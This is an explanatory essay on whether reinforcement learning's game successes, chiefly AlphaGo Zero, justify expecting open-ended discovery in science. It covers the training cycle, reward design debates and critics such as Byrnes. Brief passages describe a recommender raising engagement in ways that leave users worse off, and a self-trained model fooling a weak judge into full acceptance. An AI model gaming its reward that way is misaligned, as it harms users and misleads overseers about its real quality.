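# Whether reinforcement learning successes in games support expectations of open-ended discovery

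## How game-playing systems learn, and what people infer from them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The reward is a number that measures how well the system did, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The system has to work out from the rewards which actions are good, because programmers do not label them in advance. RL's best-known successes are in games. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists backgammon, Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the games in which RL systems have equalled or beaten human players.

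Go drew the most attention. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It won partly with moves that no human had taught it, the most famous being Move 37 of the second game.

Many people infer from such cases that similar systems will make discoveries in science, technology and other fields where nobody has fixed the rules or the score. To judge that inference, we need to know how a game-playing system learns. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, is the clearest case because it began with random play and used no human games.

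### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

RL has a few basic terms, which apply easily to Go. The state is the situation the system faces, which in Go is the board position and whose turn it is. An action is a legal move. The reward comes only at the end of the game, and in AlphaGo Zero it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a value estimate is its forecast of the outcome from a given state.

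In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues built one neural network to supply both a policy and a value estimate. For a position s, the policy p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value v is a number between −1 and +1 that forecasts the result for the player about to move. The network's internal settings start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

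The program then plays against itself, which is called self-play. Before every move, it searches by looking ahead through possible actions and their consequences. It cannot examine every continuation, because a Go board has 361 points and a game can last 300 moves, which allows far more continuations than there are atoms in the universe. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a sabbatical project, explained to Dwarkesh that the move probabilities reduce the breadth of the search, since most moves are not worth considering, and the value estimate reduces its depth, since the program can evaluate a position without playing the game to the end.

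The search runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for each move on the line. The search visits promising moves more often. At the end, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new list, π, from which the program picks its move. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities, p.

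When the game ends, the program scores it and goes back over the positions. With each one it stores the search result π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the network so as to make this quantity, the loss, smaller:

(z − v)² − π·log p

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If the network put a position at v = 0.1 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term compares two lists of probabilities. For each move, one multiplies the search's share π by the logarithm of the network's probability p, and then adds up the products. Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so the minus sign turns the sum into a positive penalty, and the penalty is large when the search settled on moves to which the network had given little chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning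 For Economics* (2026) describes this term as a measure of how well the predicted distribution matches the target. (The full formula has a third term, c‖θ‖², where θ stands for the network's settings and c is a small constant. It penalises large settings, to stop the network from fitting its training games too closely.)

So the network learns from the results of actual games to predict who will win, and it learns to propose immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better proposals and finds even better moves. During training, a new version of the network takes over the self-play only if it beats the current best in more than 55% of 400 test games. In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

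Search remained important even after long training. Silver and colleagues trained a larger network for 40 days and then rated it on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means the stronger side wins about three games in four. The network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without lookahead, and 5,185 when it used search.

### How search can pick a move the network thought improbable

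If search only confirmed the network's first proposals, the system could never get beyond them. The rule that steers each simulation prevents this. At every position the simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found beneath the move so far, and starts at zero. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U = k × P × √(visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

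P is the network's probability for the move and k is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

In an invented position with two legal moves, A and B, and k set to 1, the network gives A a probability of 98% and B a probability of 2%, and A keeps returning an average value of 0.10. The first simulations all go to A. But each visit shrinks A's bonus and raises B's, and after 99 visits the totals are about 0.198 for A and 0.199 for B, so the hundredth simulation tries B. If B's value comes back as 0.50 and stays there as the search looks deeper, B takes all the remaining simulations and finishes with 1,501 visits out of 1,600, a share of 94%. The program will very probably play B, and it will also train on that share. The second term of the loss is about 3.7 for this position, compared with about 0.2 for a network that agreed with the search, so training adjusts the network strongly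 towards B. If the deeper search had instead found a good reply to B, B's average would have dropped and the simulations would have gone back to A.

Before each search, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position, so that the search might try any legal move, even one the network rated as unlikely. The mixture was 75% network probabilities and 25% noise.

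None of this guarantees that search improves play. Jang calls the improvement a heuristic that works in practice as long as the value estimates are good. If they are wrong, the errors spread up the search tree, and the search can choose worse moves than the network proposed. His example is a program that resigns lost games early. It then has no data on how such games end, so its value estimates become less accurate for late positions and then for earlier ones. He suggests playing some of the games, perhaps a tenth, to the end, where the rules determine the result that the whole cycle depends on.

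### What the cycle takes from the game

Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge of Go beyond the rules, and the program did have to find all of its strategy itself. But the rules themselves give a learning system a great deal of help, and much of that help comes from five features of board games.

1. The rules are fixed. The program has a complete list of legal moves in every position, and the list means the same thing on the last day of training as on the first.
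2. The rules also make an exact simulator, that is, a program that shows exactly what follows from an action. Search depends on it, because each simulation has to know what the board will look like several moves on.
3. The final score is clear. Even in Go this took some arranging: human players usually stop early and agree on who owns what, which a computer cannot easily settle. Silver and colleagues trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules under which a program can count any final board without ambiguity.
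4. Repetition is cheap. A lost game costs some computing time and nothing else, so the program can afford millions of them.
5. The opponent improves in step. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, point out that the program always learns from the strongest player available, itself. Against a far weaker or far stronger opponent nearly every game would end the same way, and z would carry little information.

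### Recommending videos in the same terms

A recommender system, the software that picks what a platform shows next, can also be treated as a player. In *Recommendation Fairness* (2021), the state is a user together with the circumstances, such as the time and the search query, and the actions are the videos available. *Reinforcement learning based recommender systems* (2021), a survey, adds the user's history to the state and takes the reward from the user's feedback. One visit can correspond to one game, as in *RecoMind* (2025), where an episode ends when the user leaves the platform. The system tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where each r is the reward from one recommendation and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ close to 1, a video that earns no click itself may still be worth showing if it leads to a longer visit.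 *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) targets totals of this kind, such as all the clicks in a session or how far the user scrolls. With γ at 0, only the immediate response counts, and if that response is a click, the system only has to predict which video the user will click now. Many recommenders do this, mostly for practical reasons. Clicks arrive within seconds and platforms log them in bulk, but the later effects of a recommendation are much harder to learn because nobody has an exact simulator of a person. A company must either experiment on its users or build an approximate model of their responses, as *RecoMind* does, and that model may be wrong in ways that affect the recommendations.

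### The inference written out

In 2017 David Silver and Demis Hassabis wrote that if similar techniques worked on "other structured problems", such as protein folding or the search for new materials, society could benefit. Expectations have since grown. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who leads DeepMind, recalls knowing as soon as AlphaGo won in Seoul that the technology was ready for science, and he counts the company's later work on proofs and algorithms among the technology's results. Silver, first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, has started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, valued at $5 billion. It wants to reach superintelligence by the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the goal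 as a system that "discovers all knowledge directly through its own experience".

People seldom spell out the reasoning, but it needs something like these steps:

1. In games, RL systems found strong strategies that no human had taught them.
2. They found them by a general method, trial and error guided by reward, and not through anything peculiar to games.
3. Open fields such as science and technology give that method enough to work with.
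4. So RL systems will make discoveries in open fields.

In conversation, people tend to jump from the first line of the argument to the last. The second line has some support from games, since DeepMind's AlphaZero went on to learn chess and shogi from their rules alone, but those games share all five features listed above. The argument depends mostly on the third line, which even strong believers in the method do not take for granted. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones with many vague rewards. They expect future agents to cross it by drawing rewards from measurements of the world, such as exam results or the strength of a material.

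The conclusion needs taking apart as well, because "discoveries" can mean three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

Discovery is most like Go when results can be scored automatically. People choose the problem, and a program checks whether a result is correct or measures how good it is, as a proof checker or a speed test does. Nobody knows the answer beforehand, but the program's score can replace z, the game's outcome, in the loss. These problems may or may not also have a simulator and easily repeated trials, as Go does.

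Discovery is harder where no score exists. Hassabis gives the example of inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found a new strategy within Go. Counting stones can't settle whether a new game is deep. The training cycle would therefore have no outcome z to correct the value estimates or the search results π that depend on them. Something else would have to correct them, such as human judges, a learned sense of what is plausible or important, or a measurement that roughly tracks the real aim. Success at Go is not direct evidence that any of these would be good enough.

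Reinforcement learning systems can find strategies that their designers did not foresee, but these need not be valuable discoveries. A strategy only has to raise the reward and be something nobody had thought of. In Go this hardly matters, because winning is the whole aim and a surprising move that wins is a good move. A recommender, however, is usually rewarded for engagement, such as clicks or time spent on the platform, and a surprising way to raise engagement could leave users no better off, or worse off. Someone could therefore accept that optimisers will keep producing such surprises and still doubt that they will ever do much for science.

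## The view that the method carries over from games

Several people who built the game-playing programs expect such systems to make discoveries in science. They think Go was hard for much the same reason that science is hard, and that AlphaGo overcame that difficulty with methods that depended little on Go itself.

Hassabis made this case in March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so no program can find good moves by checking them all. AlphaGo learned which continuations were worth examining. Among them it found Move 37, which professional commentators at first thought was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Hassabis took this as the sign that "we now had the techniques to begin tackling real-world scientific problems". There are also vast numbers of ways to fold a protein or continue a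 proof, so a system that copes with such numbers in Go might cope with them elsewhere.

As evidence, Hassabis cites systems DeepMind built after AlphaGo, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms. He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo. AlphaFold is less closely related, because it learned from protein structures that experimenters had already worked out, not by trial and error. He also cites an "AI co-scientist", in which AI agents debate hypotheses. In a study at Imperial College London, it analysed decades of literature and arrived at a good hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance, but one that researchers had already spent years developing and testing.

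Retrospectives like this one tend to focus on the projects that worked, and this one gives no indication of how many did not. But Hassabis is fairly careful not to overstate the successes. He describes the scientific models as "highly specialized" and thinks that fundamental breakthroughs, such as limitless clean energy, will need general systems that can connect different subjects and form hypotheses as the best scientists do. He expects to build such systems by combining AlphaGo's search and planning with specialised tools and Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. He says that even these would need "something more" to invent a game as deep as Go.

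### The shared argument, step by step

Hassabis, Silver and Sutton make a common argument in their writings, though they have not set it out jointly. They treat discovery as a search through an enormous number of possibilities, most of them worthless. Nobody can try them all, so the searcher must judge which steps are worth trying and whether a half-finished attempt is going well. People acquire this judgement through years of practice. AlphaGo Zero acquired it from its own games, in the form of the policy p and the value estimate v, and its search and judgement then improved each other.

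The final step is that nothing in this procedure refers to a board. The loss, (z − v)² − π·log p, contains an outcome, a forecast and two lists of probabilities. That is why the procedure could learn chess and shogi as well. So it ought to work for anything that people can describe in terms of states, actions and outcomes, and they can describe a good deal of science that way:

| | Go | Proving a theorem | Finding a stronger alloy |
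|---|---|---|---|
| State | The position on the board | What remains to prove | The alloys made so far and their measurements |
| Action | A legal move | The next step of the proof | The next recipe to try |
| Outcome | A win or a loss | Whether a proof checker accepts the proof | The measured strength |
| What shows the effect of an action | The rules | The proof checker | A laboratory test, or an approximate simulation |

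The search for a new alloy is easy to describe in the same terms as a game, but harder to carry out. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before every move, and no laboratory can make 1,600 alloys to decide which one to make next. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could instead learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and use it to plan, correcting the model as real measurements come in. The model would serve the same purpose as the rules in Go, but unlike the rules it can be wrong, and the search may then settle on a recipe that the model wrongly predicts will be good.

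### One reward, many abilities

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) states the view in its most general form. It proposes that abilities such as perception, memory, language and planning all exist because they help an agent get more reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and mislead other squirrels about the hiding place, so it doesn't need a separate goal for each ability.

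Silver and colleagues' main example is Go. Researchers used to work separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and then had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result of the game, and it became good at all of these in an integrated way. Silver and colleagues argue that richer environments could yield further abilities in the same way, "and perhaps ultimately all" of those that people associate with intelligence.

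This view combines a hypothesis that intelligence can be understood as serving the pursuit of reward with a conjecture that powerful RL agents, placed in complex environments, will in practice become generally intelligent. The inference from games depends on the conjecture. In support of the conjecture, Silver and colleagues cite Go, chess, Atari video games and a robot that learned to grip objects, but they admit that all of these are far narrower than the environments animals face.

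"Reward is enough" (Silver et al., 2021) comes closest to describing open-ended discovery in an example about pebbles. Suppose an agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent collecting machines and found a company. On this view, a trivial reward in a complicated enough world could lead to new technology, and the designers would not have to choose the reward with much care.

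### Why learning from people might have a ceiling

*Reward is enough* appeared in 2021, shortly before large language models came to dominate the field. These models learn from huge collections of human writing and can do a far wider range of things than AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton accept this, but think the field lost "an agent's ability to self-discover its own knowledge" in exchange. They give several reasons why imitation can achieve only a limited amount.

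The simplest argument is that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system has already been used in training, or soon will be. New theorems and technologies are also, by definition, not in that data.

Human judges can also limit what a system learns. Developers often train language models with rewards from people who rate their answers. If the raters do not recognise a good idea, the system gets no reward for it and learns to avoid it. For example, a program whose reward came from the commentators' first impressions would have learned not to play Move 37, whereas AlphaGo's reward came from the result of the game.

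A system that learns from people inherits their mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine that an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that one trained 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by experimenting, and Silver and Sutton expect that machines will have to do the same.

They argue that experience has no such ceiling, because the data improves as the agent does. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more. For problems outside mathematics, they want "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. People may still supply these, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, whereas an expert who calls the recipe good after only reading it is judging in advance.

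This is a good argument that imitation alone will not be enough, but a weaker one that experience will be. An agent that learns from the world has to wait for the results of its actions, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials cannot be completed overnight. They mention this delay as a possible safeguard because it might slow AI self-improvement, but it would also slow medical discoveries. A program that played 4.9 million games in three days faced far less delay.

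### Enough in principle

Most critics of *Reward is enough* did not deny that a suitable reward could exist. An essay on the technology site TechTalks treated natural evolution as proof that the hypothesis is scientifically valid, but added that the pure reward approach has "some very hefty requirements" in practice. Evolution eventually produced scientists by selecting for reproductive success, but this took billions of years and a planet full of organisms. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) was harsher, calling the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objecting that it was supported by repeated assertion rather than specific evidence.

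Silver and colleagues acknowledge that one can produce any behaviour in principle by choosing a reward to fit it, so the claim that some reward would lead to a cure for Alzheimer's disease is not very informative. A laboratory would have to write that reward down, and a system would have to be able to learn from it, and either might be impossible.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, focus on how goals are written down as rewards. They agree that a single number may be enough for Go. Most real tasks involve several conflicting aims, and the usual way to combine them into one number is a weighted sum, which can miss the best compromise. Suppose a laboratory scores three alloys out of 10 for strength and for cheapness. A gets 10 and 0, B gets 0 and 10, and C gets 4 and 4. If strength has weight w and cheapness has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w for A, 10(1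 − w) for B and 4 for C. Whatever w is, either A or B gets at least 5, so C never wins, even though it is the only alloy anyone would want to build with. The laboratory could use a different formula, such as the lower of the two scores, but it would first have to notice that the weighted sum was wrong. Vamplew and colleagues add that some preferences cannot be expressed as a single number, and they recommend that agents keep a separate reward for each aim.

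In reply, Silver and Sutton propose letting the reward change. A neural network would combine measurements from the world into a reward based on what the user wants. If someone asks to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it combines the measurements. If a laboratory kept getting unusable alloys, it would complain, and the network would replace the weights with better ones.

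This works if the user can tell that things are going wrong. People can usually tell whether they feel fitter, but it is less clear that they can tell whether a strange new theory is worth ten years of work. If they can't, human judgment again limits what the agent can discover. The pebble example doesn't solve this problem either. It suggests that nearly any reward could make an agent capable, but the agent would use its abilities to get pebbles. It would look for a cure for a disease if that helped it get more of them.

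Learning from the reward is another problem. Even when AlphaGo Zero played at random, each game had a winner, so every game gave it some information. If a system received a reward of 1 for curing Alzheimer's and 0 for anything else, it would get 0 for all its early attempts and could not tell the promising ones from the hopeless ones. Silver and colleagues point out that agents can also learn by predicting what they will observe, learning to value intermediate steps, and watching what others do. But they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they choose "to accept the challenge head-on", which is reasonable for researchers but leaves the conjecture unproved.

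A more philosophical criticism is that the idea is old. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces it to the *Homo economicus* of political economy and to radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues had already answered the comparison with behaviourism by arguing that a reinforcement learner, unlike the behaviourists' subject, can build up and use an internal state. We also can't tell from the idea's origins whether it will work.

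### Ineffable Intelligence, Oak Lab and the size of the world

Silver and Sutton now each have a company built on learning from experience. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, arranged in June 2026 to train its systems on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres. The company had no product at the time. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners". In September Kahn reported that six people had joined Silver as cofounders. Three of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, had worked with him on DeepMind's StarCraft II program.

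Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern RL, started Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

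Silver's company is buying a great deal of computing power to pursue the methods that worked in games, while Sutton thinks those methods need replacing. He bases his position on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's interview with the two, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, summarises it as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton and Javed therefore regard training on synthetic data as "a big mistake".

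*Reward is enough*, which Sutton co-wrote, has an early version of the reasoning. Someone born in the Arctic needs to know about ice and polar bears, while someone born in Africa may need to know about savannah and lions. No agent has room for everything it might need in every possible life, so it has to learn about the life it is leading. A simulator is also limited, and it leaves out whatever its builders do not know. A system trained in a simulator that follows Newton's laws might find orbits nobody had thought of, but it could never find evidence that those laws are wrong.

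*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) makes the idea more exact. In a big world, extra capacity always helps an agent, with no diminishing returns, and the best possible agent of limited capacity never stops learning. The aim is to minimize average error over an unlimited time. This error has two parts, roughly forgetting things that are still useful and losing the ability to learn new things. In Go, by contrast, the rules never change, and programmers can stop training a network and still have it win games. The proposed simulator is for testing learning methods, so its world only has to be too big for the agent being tested.

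If Sutton is right, the results in games are weaker evidence than they seem. They would still show that a system can learn from its own experience without human examples. But AlphaGo Zero learned in a world that it could copy, restart and search exactly, so we cannot infer from its success how fast an agent would learn in a world where it can do none of these.

Hassabis and Sutton also disagree about language models. Hassabis wants to build on one, whereas Sutton thinks they represent about a quarter of intelligence. The most impressive recent results came from language models, which supports Hassabis's position.

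### Mathematics as a preview

Those results have changed the minds of some people who expected superintelligence to take a long time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in 88 hours. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

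His argument differs from Silver's. He claims that what works in mathematics will work in AI research, not that it will work directly in medicine or engineering. AI laboratories mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and they can measure that. AI would then speed up AI research, and the resulting better systems would handle the other fields. He has some evidence that this has begun. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI.

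Patel discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is hardly any sign yet that AI systems can pose important questions or open up deep new areas of mathematics. Patel more or less accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. He also thinks the gap matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value an idea like group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want recipes that work, and a machine that tried thousands of them would be very useful even if it never produced a deep idea.

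Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that researchers must define a metric before they can improve on it, and that defining it is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers with a list of possible measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that improvements tend to spread to other uses, as happened with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers invented for translation. This is a fair answer for AI research, but it leaves open Ord's question of whether systems that do well on such measures will also be good at choosing problems. Patel himself remarks that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, even though it can solve Millennium Prize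 problems.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same results but expects a longer wait. In a discussion on 27 November, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an explosion of self-improvement. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, put the chance before 2029 above 50%. They differ mainly over whether AI systems could keep making AI research more productive with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, until ten years of progress fitted into about six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence for this is strong enough. He still expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at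 roughly human speed.

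## The view that games supply what open problems lack

Critics of the inference from games to open-ended discovery usually accept that AlphaGo Zero found its strategy by itself, but think it could do so because Go has features that science lacks. They therefore consider its success a poor guide to how the same method would perform elsewhere. They disagree about which of those features matters most.

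Researchers have voiced this doubt for about as long as the programs have existed. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quoted researchers on how widely the methods might apply. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing". A chess program only has to maximise its score, while a self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and weigh the risk to human life. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots, pointed out that all the successes had come in settings that a computer could simulate perfectly.

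RL systems have since overcome one obstacle in that article. In 2018 no program could beat the best players of StarCraft II, where most of the map is hidden and a game can take thousands of moves. RL systems later reached that level, so hidden information and long games were not the real barrier. But StarCraft II has an exact simulator and a clear winner, so this success is weak evidence about fields that have neither.

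### The missing judge

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks open fields lack a reliable judge of ideas. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) starts by noting that AlphaZero and human mathematicians can both improve without new data from outside. AlphaZero gets better the longer it trains, and a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics.

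AlphaZero can do this because its chess simulator includes a checkmate detector that always identifies the winner correctly. AI systems can learn to prove theorems in much the same way, with the checkmate detector replaced by a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof is valid. But people built nearly all of mathematics before proof assistants existed. According to Byrnes, they could do this because good mathematicians have discernment, meaning they can sense whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know.

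Byrnes argues that how people managed without proof assistants still matters, even though anyone can now download one for free, because there is no equivalent for moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy, law or running a business. Human discernment is imperfect, but people can apply it to any of these.

He fits this into a general account in which progress needs three ingredients: generation of variations, selection of those that work better, and open-ended accumulation, in which new variations build on the survivors without any fixed stopping point. Biological evolution and science have all three, and so does AlphaGo Zero's training cycle, at least within Go. Self-play generates games, search and the final results pick out the better moves, and training stores this information in the network, so the next round starts from a higher level.

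Without the exact result, the program can still generate moves and train on them, but it may be accumulating rubbish. Byrnes gives the example of misleading AI-generated images that flooded search results. He thinks an AI that only generates ideas would still be a big deal if a person picked out the good ones. It could not go far beyond human knowledge by itself.

### Whether a judge can improve without being corrected

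Byrnes was partly answering Quintin Pope, another writer on AI safety, who had said that a system can teach itself in this way only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Such a system can produce many outputs, score them and train on the best.

An invented example shows why the quality of the judge matters. Suppose a model proposes 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, 10 are bad but convincing, and 80 are plainly bad. A perfect judge accepts only the 10 good ideas, and a model that learns to imitate them will produce good ideas. A judge that cannot tell the convincing bad ideas from the good ones accepts 20, and a model that learns to imitate those will produce good ideas half the time, up from a tenth. The judge now accepts everything the model produces, so further training changes nothing, and half the ideas are still bad. Someone watching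 only the acceptance rate would see it rise from 20% to 100% and might conclude that the model had mastered the field.

In Go this can't go on for long, because a bad move that looks convincing eventually loses games.

Byrnes agrees with Pope's condition but thinks it leaves out the most important part, that discernment can itself get better, "despite no ground truth". People who think about mathematics for years become better judges of which ideas are plausible and important. In the example, the judge would gradually learn to spot the convincing errors, and the share of good ideas could rise past one half.

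AlphaGo Zero's value estimate, v, also improves with practice, because training compares it with z, the actual result of the game. Mathematicians have no equivalent of z for correcting their taste. Byrnes likens discernment to "an internal loss function" that lets people recognize when they have found a better way to think about something, even after long confusion. His example is Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy beside his fellow mathematicians, but whose exceptional discernment let him rebuild the foundations of a large part of the subject.

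This describes discernment well, but it does not explain what keeps it from going wrong. A person's taste could also drift over the years towards ideas that are elegant and false. Mathematics is a favourable example here because mathematicians can check a proof line by line on paper and show it to colleagues. These checks are slower and less reliable than Lean, but they catch many of the same errors. Byrnes's case is stronger for judgements of importance. Checking cannot show whether a new definition deserves ten years of study, yet mathematicians have made many such choices well.

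In the same early 2025 essay, Byrnes remarked that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself, though he joked that this might already be out of date. It now is. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. Byrnes's argument did not depend on the remark, since he already expected systems with a proof checker to keep getting better at proofs. The Jacobian result also fits Pope's condition very well. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) explains that the hard part was finding the counterexample among many possibilities, and that checking it was quick.

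### Experiments need someone to choose them

Silver and Sutton would answer that real-world results can show whether an idea works. An alloy that breaks was weak, whatever anyone thought of its recipe. Byrnes allows for this by dividing selection into two kinds. One uses new evidence from outside, such as an experiment. The other uses discernment, which includes checking whether an idea is consistent with itself and with existing knowledge. Most intellectual progress uses both, though evolution relies wholly on outside evidence and mathematicians without proof assistants rely on discernment.

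Pope suggested that an AI might improve very fast if it deliberately sought out useful data, for example by running biological experiments in rapid cycles. Byrnes objects to the idea that one could therefore measure an AI's progress by counting its experiments and training runs. He compares outside evidence to fuel and discernment to "the engine and steering wheel". Someone has to choose informative experiments and work out what the results mean. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement. Often the data is already in published papers but nobody has analysed it properly, which Byrnes says happens all the time in his own neuroscience work.

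Evolution shows that discernment isn't strictly necessary, but evolution had room for an extraordinary number of failures. AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games, did too. A laboratory that can make a few hundred alloys a year does not, and the fewer trials it has, the more depends on choosing them well. Grounded rewards therefore solve only part of the problem, because someone still has to choose the next recipe after a reward shows that one has failed.

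Byrnes also considers a cynic's objection that people may have no real discernment either, since the fields he lists as lacking an automatic judge are nearly all a mess and have made hardly any progress in fifty years. The cynic adds that armies give up old strategies only after terrible defeats, and that bad companies disappear only when they go bankrupt. Byrnes grants that there is "a kernel of truth in that" but finds it much too strong. Even if the cynic were right, this would not support the inference from games, because open fields would be hard for everyone, and an AI that matched human discernment in them would have gained less than it seems.

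### Keeping what has been learned

Byrnes claimed in 2025 that language models had not solved this problem because their selection did not accumulate. He never denied that they have discernment, and a chatbot asked whether an idea is plausible will usually give a decent answer. But scientists who realise that a belief is wrong drop it for good, and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out. When a language model corrects a mistake partway through a task, the correction stays in its context window, the text it is working with at that moment. It does not change the network's weights, the internal settings that hold most of the model's knowledge.

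Byrnes still held this view in early 2026, when he discussed it with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He imagined millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and a global economy. He does not think the models would build up knowledge in the same open-ended way. He thinks a model might well invent schemes, an important concept in modern geometry, if it already had all the necessary knowledge. But he doubts that it could then work with the concept for months and build a field on it while holding everything in its context window.

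Liron suggested that another process could write down what the AI had learned and retrain it every few days. Byrnes thinks that continually adding knowledge to the weights would take a different kind of system, because the additions have to be "actually good". Retraining a model on its own notes will help only if something has picked out the notes worth keeping, so a judge is still needed. However, the experiment in the box cannot be run, and a person in an office doesn't start from nothing either. A model that could learn a new field for a few months would be very useful, even if it could not rebuild civilisation.

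Byrnes still thinks AI could make open-ended discoveries. In his replies to comments on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he says he expects some future advance to bring all three ingredients to every field, including mathematics without proof assistants, because this has already happened in humans. He also believes the human brain gets its abilities from RL and planning. So he roughly agrees with Silver about where AI is heading, but he shares the view of Silver's critics that success at board games is weak evidence for it.

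### Why a goal can hide the way to it

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that even if a field could measure exactly how close each attempt came to the goal, that measure might still lead a search the wrong way. *Questioning Objectives* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) opens their book on this theme, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*.

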